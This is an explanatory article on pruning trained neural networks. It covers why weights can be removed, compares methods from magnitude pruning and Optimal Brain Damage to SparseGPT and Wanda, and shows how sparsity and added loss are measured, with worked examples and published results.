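# What prunable weights show about how a trained neural network works

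## What pruning is, and three explanations of why it works

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, usually by setting some of its parameters to zero, with the aim of keeping its performance nearly the same. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, mostly to save memory and computation. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) gathered results from 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, but could not tell which method was best because the field was too disorganized. The results did consistently show that several methods shrink a network a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy, and that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy.

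The reason pruning works matters for more than efficiency, because people sometimes cite removable weights as evidence that a network is a bundle of heuristics (rules of thumb that each handle some of the cases) rather than one coherent algorithm. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on gene activity, uses pruning results to support a related but weaker claim, that redundancy is a general property of networks with more parameters than they need.

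### Weights, layers, heads and loss

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron has one weight for every number the previous layer produced. The neuron multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, then outputs the sum or, in a common design, zero if the sum is negative. Running an input through all the layers in order is called a forward pass.

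Every neuron has a weight for each of its inputs, so the number of weights grows fast as layers get larger. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a small network with layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the first layer has 784 × 300 = 235,200 weights, the second has 30,000 and the third has 1,000, for a total of 266,200. Large language models have billions of weights.

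The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier or a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Each training step computes the average loss over many examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that would lower it. Language-model researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called perplexity.

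Most language models are transformers, which have another kind of component, the attention head. For each word in a text, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the words it has access to and passes on a mixture of information from them in those proportions. The head's weights determine where the attention goes, and each attention layer runs several heads in parallel. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) found heads with quite simple behaviour in the language model BERT after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some heads linked words that occurred in both sentences, and others attended to the word just before or just after.

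Zeroing a weight means setting it to 0 and keeping it there. Its product with any input is then 0, which has the same effect as cutting the connection. Blalock and colleagues write a network as f(x; W), for input x and weights W, and the pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′). The mask M has a 0 or a 1 for every weight, and ⊙ multiplies M and W′ entry by entry. The prime on W′ marks that retraining may have changed the surviving weights.

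Unstructured pruning deletes single weights scattered through the network, while structured pruning deletes whole neurons, heads, layers or filters (the small pattern detectors of an image network). Deleting a neuron removes a row or a column from a layer's table of weights. Researchers can remove a head by setting all its weights to zero or, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, by replacing its output with the average output over the training data, so that later layers still receive a number of the usual size.

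### Sparsity and compression ratio

Sparsity, s, is the fraction of weights removed. The compression ratio is the original number of weights divided by the number kept, or 1/(1 − s). The ratio is 2 at 50% sparsity, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. At those levels, the digit network above would keep 133,100, 26,620 and 2,662 of its weights. Going from 90% to 99% sparsity divides the number of remaining weights by ten, just as going from 0% to 90% does, although it removes only 9% of the original weights.

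Pruning papers use the same terms differently, which can mislead readers. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) notes that some papers define the compression ratio as the inverse of what others use, so keeping a tenth of the weights gives a ratio of 10 in one paper and 10% in another. Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the fraction of weights that remains. Bhaskar and colleagues count heads and whole layers, not weights, so their 50% doesn't mean 50% of the weights.

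*Connectivity Matters* (2021) describes a subtler problem with measuring sparsity. If pruning removes every connection leading out of a neuron, the weights leading into it can no longer affect the network's output, but they still count as kept in the mask. The effective sparsity is then higher than the reported sparsity, and the difference can matter at extreme sparsities.

### Why a weight may be removable

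A weight may do almost nothing because its value is close to zero, because the number it multiplies is nearly always zero, or because the result has little effect on later layers. The small digit classifiers in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) are close to a pure example of such redundancy. When the task was to tell a 0 from a 1, removing the smallest 99% of weights without retraining lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of most classifiers by only about 0.00001. When the task was to tell a 4 from a 9, which is harder, the loss was in the hundredths. Without retraining, the remaining weights could not have changed to compensate, so the deleted weights as a group must have mattered very little.

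A weight may be prunable because another weight duplicates it, but even an exact copy does not guarantee that deletion is harmless. Suppose two neurons give the same output h for every input, and the next layer multiplies one by a and the other by b, so it receives (a + b)h. If the first neuron is deleted, the next layer receives only bh. This does no harm if b increases to a + b, or if the next layer can tolerate the smaller input, for instance because it depends only on whether the total is above some threshold and bh still is. Otherwise the output changes.

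Removability and duplication are therefore separate properties, and *Frivolous Units* (2019) shows that either can occur without the other. One can widen a network by adding neurons that resemble no existing neuron and that the output layer ignores. All of these neurons can be removed, although none is a copy. There is older, strong evidence for duplication in the loose sense that some weights can be predicted from others. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) could in the best case predict more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest without any drop in accuracy. This doesn't show that those weights could be set to zero, because the networks still used the predicted values.

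During retraining, the remaining weights may also learn to do what the pruned weights did. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) removed 25–50% of the filters in image networks at random, retrained what was left, and matched the performance of the best methods for choosing filters. Random pruning removes useful filters along with useless ones, so the recovery has to come from the retraining. Most of the methods that Blalock and colleagues surveyed also train a network, prune it, and then retrain it to recover the lost accuracy. The resulting sparsity figures therefore combine weights that were idle, weights that were duplicated, and weights whose function was relearned, in unknown proportions.

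In principle, one can tell the three explanations apart by measuring the loss after each deletion and again after further training. Deleting an idle weight does no harm, whichever other weights are deleted with it. Deleting a duplicated weight does little harm if the network has spare capacity, but more if its duplicate is deleted too. If the remaining weights have to relearn what the deleted ones did, the loss jumps on deletion and comes back down only with further training.

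### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for why a trained network has so many removable weights is excess capacity, meaning that the network has more weights than the function it learned requires, and a smaller one would have done. This is plausible because nobody knows in advance how large a network a task needs. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes the common strategy as training a network that is too large and compressing it afterwards.

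However, spare capacity can lie in combinations of weights rather than in individual weights. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, so they knew how large the task was. For each student, they counted how many directions they had to keep to recover its performance, where a direction is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron raised the count by about 10.8. Beyond the teacher's width, each added neuron raised it by only 1.7, although it brought 21 new parameters. Most of the new capacity was therefore spare, but the number of weights that one-shot pruning had to keep continued to grow. Pruning exposed only part of the spare capacity because the redundancy lay in combinations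 of weights. These were toy networks, and on handwritten digits the count of directions kept rising with width. Still, the result means that a network being hard to prune is only weak evidence that it uses all of its capacity.

The by-product explanation is that the extra weights help training find a good solution and are not needed afterwards. Hoefler and colleagues review evidence that networks with surplus parameters are easier to train, and *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes two ways the surplus might help. It may make the network more likely to contain a small subnetwork with favourable starting weights, which is the idea behind lottery tickets. Or it may smooth the loss as a function of the weights, so that small downhill steps reliably lead to a good solution. Advocates of the by-product and excess-capacity explanations agree that the finished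 function fits into fewer weights, but disagree about whether training could have started with fewer.

The remaining explanation is that networks have overlapping heuristics, which are several partly independent mechanisms that do the same job, so some can be removed while others still work. For example, a model that judges whether a film review is favourable might count words of praise and, separately, give extra weight to the closing sentence. If either mechanism were removed, the model would still judge most reviews correctly. The two mechanisms are not copies of each other, and they would fail on different reviews.

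These explanations can all be true of one network because they concern different questions: how many weights the trained function needs, what the surplus weights did during training, and how the computation is divided among the weights in use. Different explanations can also apply to different weights. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) trained pruned architectures from new random weights. With structured pruning, these networks matched or beat the ones that were pruned and retrained. When individual weights were removed instead, they mostly matched on small datasets but did worse on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. Excess capacity fits the structured results well but does not fully explain the ImageNet shortfall.

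The explanations part company on four questions.

| Question | Excess capacity | By-product of training | Overlapping heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a smaller network trained from scratch match? | Yes | No | No firm prediction |
| Do the surviving weights need the dense run's early values? | No | Yes; fresh random values do worse | No firm prediction |
| Do several nearly separate subnetworks each preserve the behavior? | Possible, not required | Not required | Yes |
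| Does prunability fall with more data or training? | Yes, as spare capacity fills up | No firm prediction | No firm prediction; it could rise if one mechanism wins out |

If the small network does poorly when trained from scratch, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may only have needed a longer run or a different learning rate. The entry about early values applies mainly to the lottery version of the by-product view. If surplus weights help by smoothing the loss throughout training, a small network trained alone may do poorly even with the right starting values.

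Two separate subnetworks that each perform the task could be copies of one mechanism or two different heuristics, so researchers also need to check whether they behave differently on unusual inputs. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for disjoint subnetworks in BERT, each with its own solution to the task. They found subnetworks that behaved differently, but all of them shared the same nine attention heads.

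Experiments with other forms of compression suggest that networks have less spare capacity after more training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured how far they could compress a model before its loss rose by a fixed amount, and took a small margin as a sign that the model was using its capacity. They tested copies of the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. Later copies mostly tolerated less quantization (rounding the weights to a limited set of values) and less factorization (replacing a table of weights with a product of smaller ones), as the excess-capacity explanation predicts if training gradually uses up spare capacity. The researchers also deleted attention heads at random and retrained briefly, but the loss curves were so rugged that they did not try to compare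 the copies. Their experiments therefore leave open whether more training makes a model harder to prune.

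## Choosing which weights to remove

Pruning methods give each weight a score that estimates the harm of deleting it, then remove the weights with the lowest scores. Measuring the loss after deleting every possible set of the required size would be more direct, but it is impossible even for tiny networks, because there are about 10²⁹ ways to pick half of just 100 weights. The scores that take the least computation depend only on the weights themselves, while those that take more also depend on how the network responds to data. Some methods also adjust the remaining weights, which changes what a successful result shows about the network.

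### Magnitude pruning

The cheapest score is a weight's absolute value, or magnitude. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, used it in a procedure with three steps:

1. Train the dense network in the usual way.
2. In each layer, delete every weight whose magnitude is below a threshold. The threshold is the standard deviation of the layer's weights times a number that the researcher chooses.
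3. Retrain the surviving weights, starting from their trained values.

If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, a multiplier of 1 deletes about 68% of them. Han and colleagues pruned and retrained the network several times, using lower thresholds for layers where deletion did more damage. In AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, the first layer was the most sensitive. They suspected that it had less redundancy than later layers because it reads only the image's three colour channels. Without losing accuracy, they could delete about half of AlexNet's weights with no retraining, and eight in nine with repeated retraining.

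Weight magnitudes depend partly on the training procedure. Researchers often add a penalty to the loss to keep weights small. Han and colleagues found that a penalty on absolute values, which pushes many weights close to zero, gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, while a penalty on squared values gave better accuracy after retraining. The number of weights one can delete without retraining therefore depends on training choices as well as the task.

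Deleting the smallest weights would be the best choice if changing any weight by a given amount did the same harm. That assumption is often false, because a small weight can multiply a large input.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, had proposed a better-founded score in 1989. They wanted to know how much the training loss would rise if a weight went to zero, which they called the weight's saliency. Measuring this directly would mean re-evaluating the network once for every weight, so they estimated it from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss E:

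δE = Σ gᵢ·δwᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ·δwᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ·δwᵢ·δwⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss as weight i changes, and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, meaning how fast that slope itself changes. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, and Hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of changing one depends on a change in the other. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, H. Le Cun and colleagues made three approximations:

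- Training has converged to a minimum of the loss, so every slope gᵢ is zero and the first sum disappears.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion would cost alone, so the sum over pairs disappears.
- The loss is close to quadratic near the minimum, so the higher-order terms disappear.

Only ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ·δwᵢ² is left. Deleting weight i means changing it by −wᵢ, so its saliency is

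sᵢ = ½·Hᵢᵢ·wᵢ²

Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 100, and another is 0.5 with a curvature of 1. Deleting the first raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, and deleting the second raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. Magnitude pruning would delete the first because it is smaller, even though this raises the loss four times as much.

The procedure is to train the network, compute the curvatures, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, and retrain, repeating as often as needed. Computing the curvatures Hᵢᵢ takes about as much work as computing the gradient, since both come from a backward pass through the layers. Computing the pairwise terms would take far more work. The main test network, which recognised handwritten digits, had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had 6.5 million entries.

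In that network, deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that Le Cun and colleagues could not plot the result on the same scale. The summed saliencies of the deleted weights matched the measured rise in loss until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted, after which the loss rose faster than the sum. The researchers attributed this to the neglected pairwise terms, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and the higher-order terms, which matter more once the deletions reach larger weights. Saliency is therefore more reliable for ranking weights than for predicting how much the loss will rise when many are deleted together.

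Saliency is also relative to one measure of performance, so a weight that matters by that measure may be expendable by another. Le Cun and colleagues used the method on a larger digit network and removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before.

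### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) dropped the assumption that weights do not interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, still assumes a converged network and a nearly quadratic loss, but it keeps the pairwise terms. It can therefore estimate how much the loss will rise if weight i is set to zero and all the other weights adjust to compensate as well as they can.

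Mathematically, this means minimising ½·δwᵀHδw over all possible changes δw, subject to the condition that weight i changes by exactly −wᵢ. The standard method for such problems, a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives Hδw + λeᵢ = 0, where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Therefore δw = −λH⁻¹eᵢ, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Write vᵢ for the i-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹. The condition on weight i then requires λ = wᵢ/vᵢ, and the results are:

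- Change in all the weights: δw = −(wᵢ/vᵢ)·H⁻¹eᵢ
- Rise in the loss: wᵢ²/(2vᵢ)

If no two weights interact, vᵢ is 1/Hᵢᵢ and the rise in loss is ½·Hᵢᵢ·wᵢ², as in Optimal Brain Damage. If all the curvatures are also equal, ranking weights by this rise gives the same order as ranking them by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork therefore describe the two older methods as special cases of theirs.

Suppose two weights are both 0.5 and H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], so each has a curvature of 1 and they interact strongly. Deleting the first without changing the second raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. If the second weight can move by d, the increase is ½(0.25 − 0.9d + d²), which is smallest at d = 0.45. The second weight then becomes 0.95, and the loss rises by about 0.024. The formula gives the same answer, since v for the first weight is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, and 0.25/(2 × 5.26) ≈ 0.024.

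Adjusting the second weight reduces the rise in loss by 81% because that weight can replace most of the first one's effect. If the pairwise term were 0, the loss would still rise by 0.125 after adjustment. If the term were 1, the two weights would be perfect substitutes, and the second could move to 1.0 with no rise in the loss.

The same example shows why the effects of separate deletions can't be added together. Deleting both weights raises the loss by ½(0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.475, but their saliencies under Optimal Brain Damage sum to only 0.25. Once the first weight is gone and the second has moved to 0.95, deleting the second raises the loss by a further 0.451, compared with 0.125 at the start. A method that scores all the weights once and deletes many together would miss that either weight can be deleted with little increase in loss, but not both. The survey *Methods for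 Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same problem with magnitude pruning, which can remove weights too early, before the removal of others makes them important.

Hassibi and Stork therefore deleted one weight at a time:

1. Train a reasonably large network to a minimum of the loss.
2. Compute H⁻¹.
3. Find the weight with the smallest wᵢ²/(2vᵢ). If this is much smaller than the current loss, delete the weight. Otherwise stop, and retrain if desired.
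4. Change all the other weights according to the formula and return to step 2.

One test compared Optimal Brain Surgeon with two older methods on a nine-weight network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. After one training run, each method chose a different weight to delete. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still computed XOR without retraining, while the other two could not relearn it even with retraining. From other starting weights, the older methods sometimes chose the right weight, but Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On three small benchmark problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy, again without retraining.

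Hassibi and Stork concluded that expecting retraining to repair many wrong deletions was wishful thinking. This holds for their nine-weight network, which had no spare weights, but it is less true of large networks. Hoefler and colleagues describe a comparison on the image classifiers VGG and AlexNet in which the error before retraining was below 5% with a second-order method and above 73% with magnitude pruning. After retraining, the second-order method's compression ratios were similar or only slightly better. Its main advantage was that it needed far fewer retraining steps, over 40 times fewer for AlexNet.

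Optimal Brain Surgeon is hard to use on larger networks because the Hessian H is so large. Even for Frankle and Carbin's small digit classifier, H has about 71 billion entries. Hassibi and Stork could build its inverse in one pass through the training data, but they still had to store the inverse and update it after each deletion.

### Preserving the output of one layer

For large language models, even the retraining in Han and colleagues' procedure usually takes too much computation. Two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, avoid retraining by pruning one layer at a time and trying to preserve that layer's output. Researchers run a small amount of text, called calibration data, through the model and record the layer's inputs X. If the layer's weights are W, its output is WX, and both methods look for sparse weights Ŵ that minimize the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖².

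*Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) explains that the assumptions of Optimal Brain Surgeon hold exactly for this problem, because the squared error is quadratic in the weights and starts at its minimum of zero, where the dense layer reproduces its own output. Each neuron's output depends only on its own row of W, so weights in different rows do not interact. All the rows of W share one Hessian, 2XXᵀ, which has one row and one column for each input to the layer. The digit classifier's first layer has 784 inputs and 300 neurons, so this matrix has about 615,000 entries, whereas a Hessian over all the layer's weights would have about 55 billion.

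Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is the sum of one input's squared values over the calibration data, so weights on large inputs have high curvature. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two inputs rise and fall together. In the second worked example, two nearly proportional inputs would produce the pairwise term of 0.9.

Finding the best sparse weights exactly is still too hard, so Frantar and colleagues removed one weight at a time, choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and readjusted the remaining weights in its row after each step. This took a little over an hour for a medium-sized image network on one graphics processor. But the time grows with roughly the fourth power of a layer's width, so the method is too slow for the largest language models.

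### Wanda

The cheaper of the two 2023 methods uses no matrix inverse and adjusts no weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, called it Wanda, for "weights and activations". Its score is a weight's magnitude times the size of its input, |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖, where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squares over all the calibration tokens. The procedure for each layer is:

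1. Run 128 sequences of web text through the model and compute ‖Xⱼ‖ for every input.
2. Multiply the magnitude of each weight by the size of its input.
3. For each output neuron separately, delete the required fraction of its weights, starting with the lowest scores.
4. Recompute the inputs to the next layer using the pruned layer, and repeat.

Deleting weight Wᵢⱼ changes neuron i's output by Wᵢⱼ times input j, so the squared error over the calibration data is Wᵢⱼ²·‖Xⱼ‖², the square of the Wanda score. As Sun and colleagues point out, Wanda is Optimal Brain Damage with the layer's output error in place of the training loss. In the first worked example, the curvature of 100 would come from an input ten times as large as the other weight's. Wanda would score the two weights 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and would correctly remove the weight of 0.5 first.

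The size of the inputs matters especially in language models with more than about 6 billion parameters, where a few features are about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and to 17.29 with magnitude pruning. When they compared magnitudes only among weights that share an input, the perplexity was 8.86. Most of magnitude pruning's failure in this model therefore seems to come from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size. Wanda's perplexity rose from 7.26 to 7.95 when they ranked all of a layer's weights together instead of ranking each neuron's weights separately. They did not find this advantage for per-neuron ranking in image classifiers.

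### SparseGPT

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, kept the adjustment step of Optimal Brain Surgeon and made it fast enough for models with 175 billion parameters. The layer's weights form a table with one row per output neuron and one column per input. For each layer, SparseGPT works as follows:

1. Run 128 segments of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model, and compute H = XXᵀ and its inverse. A small constant added to the diagonal keeps the inverse stable.
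2. Take the first 128 columns, score each weight by wᵢ²/vᵢ, and mark the lowest-scoring weights for deletion. (The factor of ½ disappears because H here is XXᵀ and not 2XXᵀ.)
3. Go through these columns from left to right. Whenever a marked weight goes to zero, adjust the weights to its right in the same row using the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula.
4. Move to the next 128 columns, whose weights have already changed, and score them in the same way.

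Adjusting only the weights to the right of a deleted weight saves time because every row can use the same matrix inverse. If all the remaining weights in a row could move, each row would need its own inverse, because each row has lost different weights. When only those to the right can move, the set of movable weights at a given column is the same in every row. The running time then grows with the third power of the layer's width instead of the fourth, and pruning a model with 175 billion parameters takes about four hours on one graphics processor. However, fewer weights are available to compensate for a deletion, and none are available in the last column.

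Pruning OPT-6.7B, an open language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to 50% sparsity raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 11.55 with SparseGPT and to 969 with magnitude pruning. Larger models degraded less at the same sparsity. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues found nearly the same perplexity with SparseGPT (7.22) and Wanda (7.26). Wanda took 5.6 seconds to compute its scores for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, while SparseGPT took 1,353 seconds.

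| Method | Score (lowest goes first) | What it costs to compute | Adjusts survivors? | When the ranking is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Size of the weight | A sort, with no data | No | All weights have the same curvature |
| Wanda | Size of the weight × size of its input | A forward pass over calibration text | No | Inputs do not rise and fall together, and the layer's output error reflects the loss |
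| Optimal Brain Damage | ½·Hᵢᵢ·wᵢ² | About the same as a gradient | No | Weights do not interact |
| SparseGPT | wᵢ²/vᵢ within a layer | One forward pass and a matrix inverse for each layer | Yes, to the right in the same row | The layer's output error reflects the loss |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | wᵢ²/(2vᵢ) over the whole network | The inverse of the full Hessian | Yes, all of them | The loss is quadratic near the trained weights |

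SparseGPT and Wanda are no longer the best methods, but researchers still compare new ones against them. *Wanda++* (Yang et al., 2025) adds gradient information from a block of layers and reports perplexities up to 32% lower than Wanda's. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a method based on the original Optimal Brain Damage score with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. They estimated the curvatures with little extra computation by using Adam, a common training algorithm that already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. For a converged model, that average roughly approximates the curvature. Because the score approximates a change in the whole model's loss, they could rank weights across all layers together. Scores based on a single layer's output error do not allow this, so users of SparseGPT and Wanda normally remove the same fraction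 of weights from every layer.

### Idle and duplicated weights

Without retraining, magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Wanda find only idle weights, because the remaining weights keep their old values. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights raises perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26, an extra loss of about 0.25 per token, so those weights are nearly but not completely idle as a group.

Reconstruction adjusts the remaining weights to restore a layer's original output, so it also makes it possible to remove weights whose function the others can take over. Neither weight in the second worked example is idle, but pruning can remove either one with little added error if it adjusts the other. A model that stays accurate after SparseGPT may therefore have lost idle weights, duplicated weights or both.

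Pruning with and without adjusting the remaining weights gives an estimate of how much of the deleted weights' effect the remaining ones can reproduce. Sun and colleagues made this comparison using Wanda on LLaMA-7B. At 50% sparsity, adjustment did not help: perplexity was 7.32 with it and 7.26 without it. At 70% sparsity, adjustment lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65. Deletion alone added about 2.7 nats of loss per token, and adjustment removed about 1.05 of that, or 39%. The weights Wanda deletes first thus seem to be mostly ones whose effect, if any, the remaining weights cannot easily reproduce, while those deleted between 50% and 70% sparsity seem to include many that overlap with the remaining weights. Even after adjustment, the model was far worse than the unpruned one, so the rest of the layer could not replace much of what the deleted weights did.

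Adjusting the remaining weights helps more when the choice of which weights to remove is worse. Frantar and Alistarh measured a perplexity of 14.62 for the dense OPT-1.3B model and about 17,000 after magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity. AdaPrune, an earlier method that also selects weights by magnitude but then adjusts the rest, reached 32.52, so adjustments within each layer could repair most of the damage. SparseGPT, which also accounts for interactions between weights when selecting which to remove, reached 17.46.

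However, a gain from reconstruction does not show that particular weights had particular duplicates. In an experiment described in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026), an AI agent found that pruning shrank some neurons' outputs by more than half and others by less than 10%. A simple correction that rebalances a layer's rows and columns after pruning captured 92% of the improvement available from a full least-squares reconstruction. This was one case study in a guide to AI-assisted research, but the agent tested the correction on five model sizes and three model families. Scaling up a neuron's remaining weights helps only if their combined contribution tends to rise and fall with that of the deleted weights, so there is still some overlap. But the overlap is between two sums over many weights, and doesn't require any single weight to duplicate another.

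Layer-wise reconstruction can also detect only some kinds of duplication. It can exploit two neurons with similar outputs, because the next layer receives correlated inputs from them, but not two attention heads in different layers that do the same job, because each layer has to reproduce its own output. A model could therefore contain many overlapping heuristics and still prune badly with SparseGPT. The duplication this method does find may hold only for text like the calibration data, since two inputs that are correlated on web pages may not be correlated elsewhere.

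Retraining removes most of the differences between the methods. Jang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B, whose dense perplexity was 5.47, to 70% sparsity. Without retraining, the perplexity was about 44,000 with magnitude pruning, 69.91 with Wanda and 26.02 with SparseGPT. After the same amount of retraining, it was 7.72, 8.06 and 7.74 respectively. Magnitude pruning had left the model unusable, but after retraining it gave about the same perplexity as SparseGPT, much as the randomly pruned image networks caught up with carefully pruned ones.

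## Measuring how much of a network can be removed

The prunability of a network is the highest sparsity it can reach within a stated loss tolerance, under a stated pruning procedure. A claim such as "90% of the weights are removable" has no definite meaning without a tolerance and a procedure. Jang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B in several ways at four sparsities and evaluated every pruned model on the same text, a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. Depending on the tolerance and the procedure, the model's prunability in their results ranges from below 70% to 99%.

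### How much extra loss to allow

The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss per token in nats, which is easier to compare when perplexities run from 5 to 44,000. The dense LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 (1.70 nats). At 70% sparsity, magnitude pruning gives about 44,000 (10.69 nats) before retraining and 7.72 (2.04 nats) after, while gradual pruning with retraining gives 7.52 (2.02 nats). At 99% sparsity, gradual pruning gives 19.67 (2.98 nats).

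Subtracting the dense model's loss of 1.70 nats from the pruned model's loss gives the extra loss due to pruning. An extra loss of d multiplies the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by e^(−d). An extra loss of 0.32 nats leaves 73% of the original probability, and 1.28 nats leaves 28%. One-shot magnitude pruning adds 9 nats, which leaves about one part in 8,000. Uniform guessing over LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, and the magnitude-pruned model did worse than that.

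The table shows the extra loss on WikiText-2, calculated from the perplexities that Jang and colleagues report.

| Procedure | 70% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, no retraining | 8.99 | no valid result | 10.34 | no valid result |
| SparseGPT, no retraining | 1.56 | 5.62 | 6.93 | no valid result |
| Magnitude, then retraining | 0.34 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 2.22 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.87 |
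| Gradual pruning with retraining | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

With a tolerance of 0.25 nats, the model's prunability is below 70% under every procedure in the table. With a tolerance of 1 nat, it is at least 95% for gradual pruning and at least 90% for magnitude pruning followed by retraining, but still below 70% for SparseGPT alone. With a tolerance of 1.5 nats, it rises to 99% for gradual pruning.

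No tolerance for added loss is correct in itself, but differences between dense models give some sense of scale. The dense LLaMA-2-13B has almost twice as many weights as the 7B model and a perplexity of 4.88, which makes its loss 0.11 nats lower. Even the best result with 70% of weights removed increases the loss by nearly three times that much, which is substantial. Older pruning work often used a much stricter standard. Han and colleagues removed eight in nine of AlexNet's weights with no loss of accuracy, so their figure isn't comparable with a 90% result that adds most of a nat. A pruned model can also stay within a tolerance on average loss while losing particular abilities.

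### How much retraining to allow

Every retrained model in the table was trained for 4,000 steps, with 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 524 million tokens in total. The text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. Meta trained LLaMA-2 on about two trillion tokens, so the retraining used less than 0.03% as much text, but still far more than the 128 sequences that SparseGPT and Wanda need for calibration.

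For most of the retrained models, Jang and colleagues deleted all the chosen weights at once and then trained the rest. Their own method, BEST, spreads the deletions over the first half of the retraining:

1. Start from the dense pretrained model and train it at a learning rate that rises from zero over the first 400 steps and then falls.
2. After every 40 steps, recompute the Adam-based Optimal Brain Damage scores.
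3. Delete enough of the model's lowest-scoring weights to reach the sparsity scheduled for that step.
4. Stop deleting after 2,000 steps and train the surviving weights for the remaining 2,000.

The schedule follows a cubic curve. When a fraction τ of the pruning phase is complete, the sparsity is S·(1 − (1 − τ)³), where S is the final sparsity. For a target of 99%, the first deletion removes about 6% of the weights. The sparsity reaches 57% after 500 steps, 87% after 1,000 and 97% after 1,500, so the last quarter of the phase removes less than 2% of the original weights. The schedule deletes most weights early, when the model can easily spare them, and slows down as each remaining weight matters more. On the small model OPT-125M at 90% sparsity, the cubic schedule gave a perplexity of 43.84, against 47.51 for a schedule that deleted weights at a constant rate.

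To isolate the effect of the schedule, Jang and colleagues deleted all the weights in one step using the same score, then retrained for the same number of steps. At 70% sparsity, the one-step version's perplexity was 0.01 worse than the gradual version's. At 90% its perplexity was 14.11, against 11.60 for the gradual version, and at 99% it was worse by 8.68, or about 0.37 nats. One large deletion leaves the model with a very high loss, and retraining then ends in a worse solution. Gradual deletion avoids that jump. Each round of scoring also reflects how the surviving weights have changed since the previous round, which addresses the problem that Hassibi and Stork solved by deleting one weight at a time.

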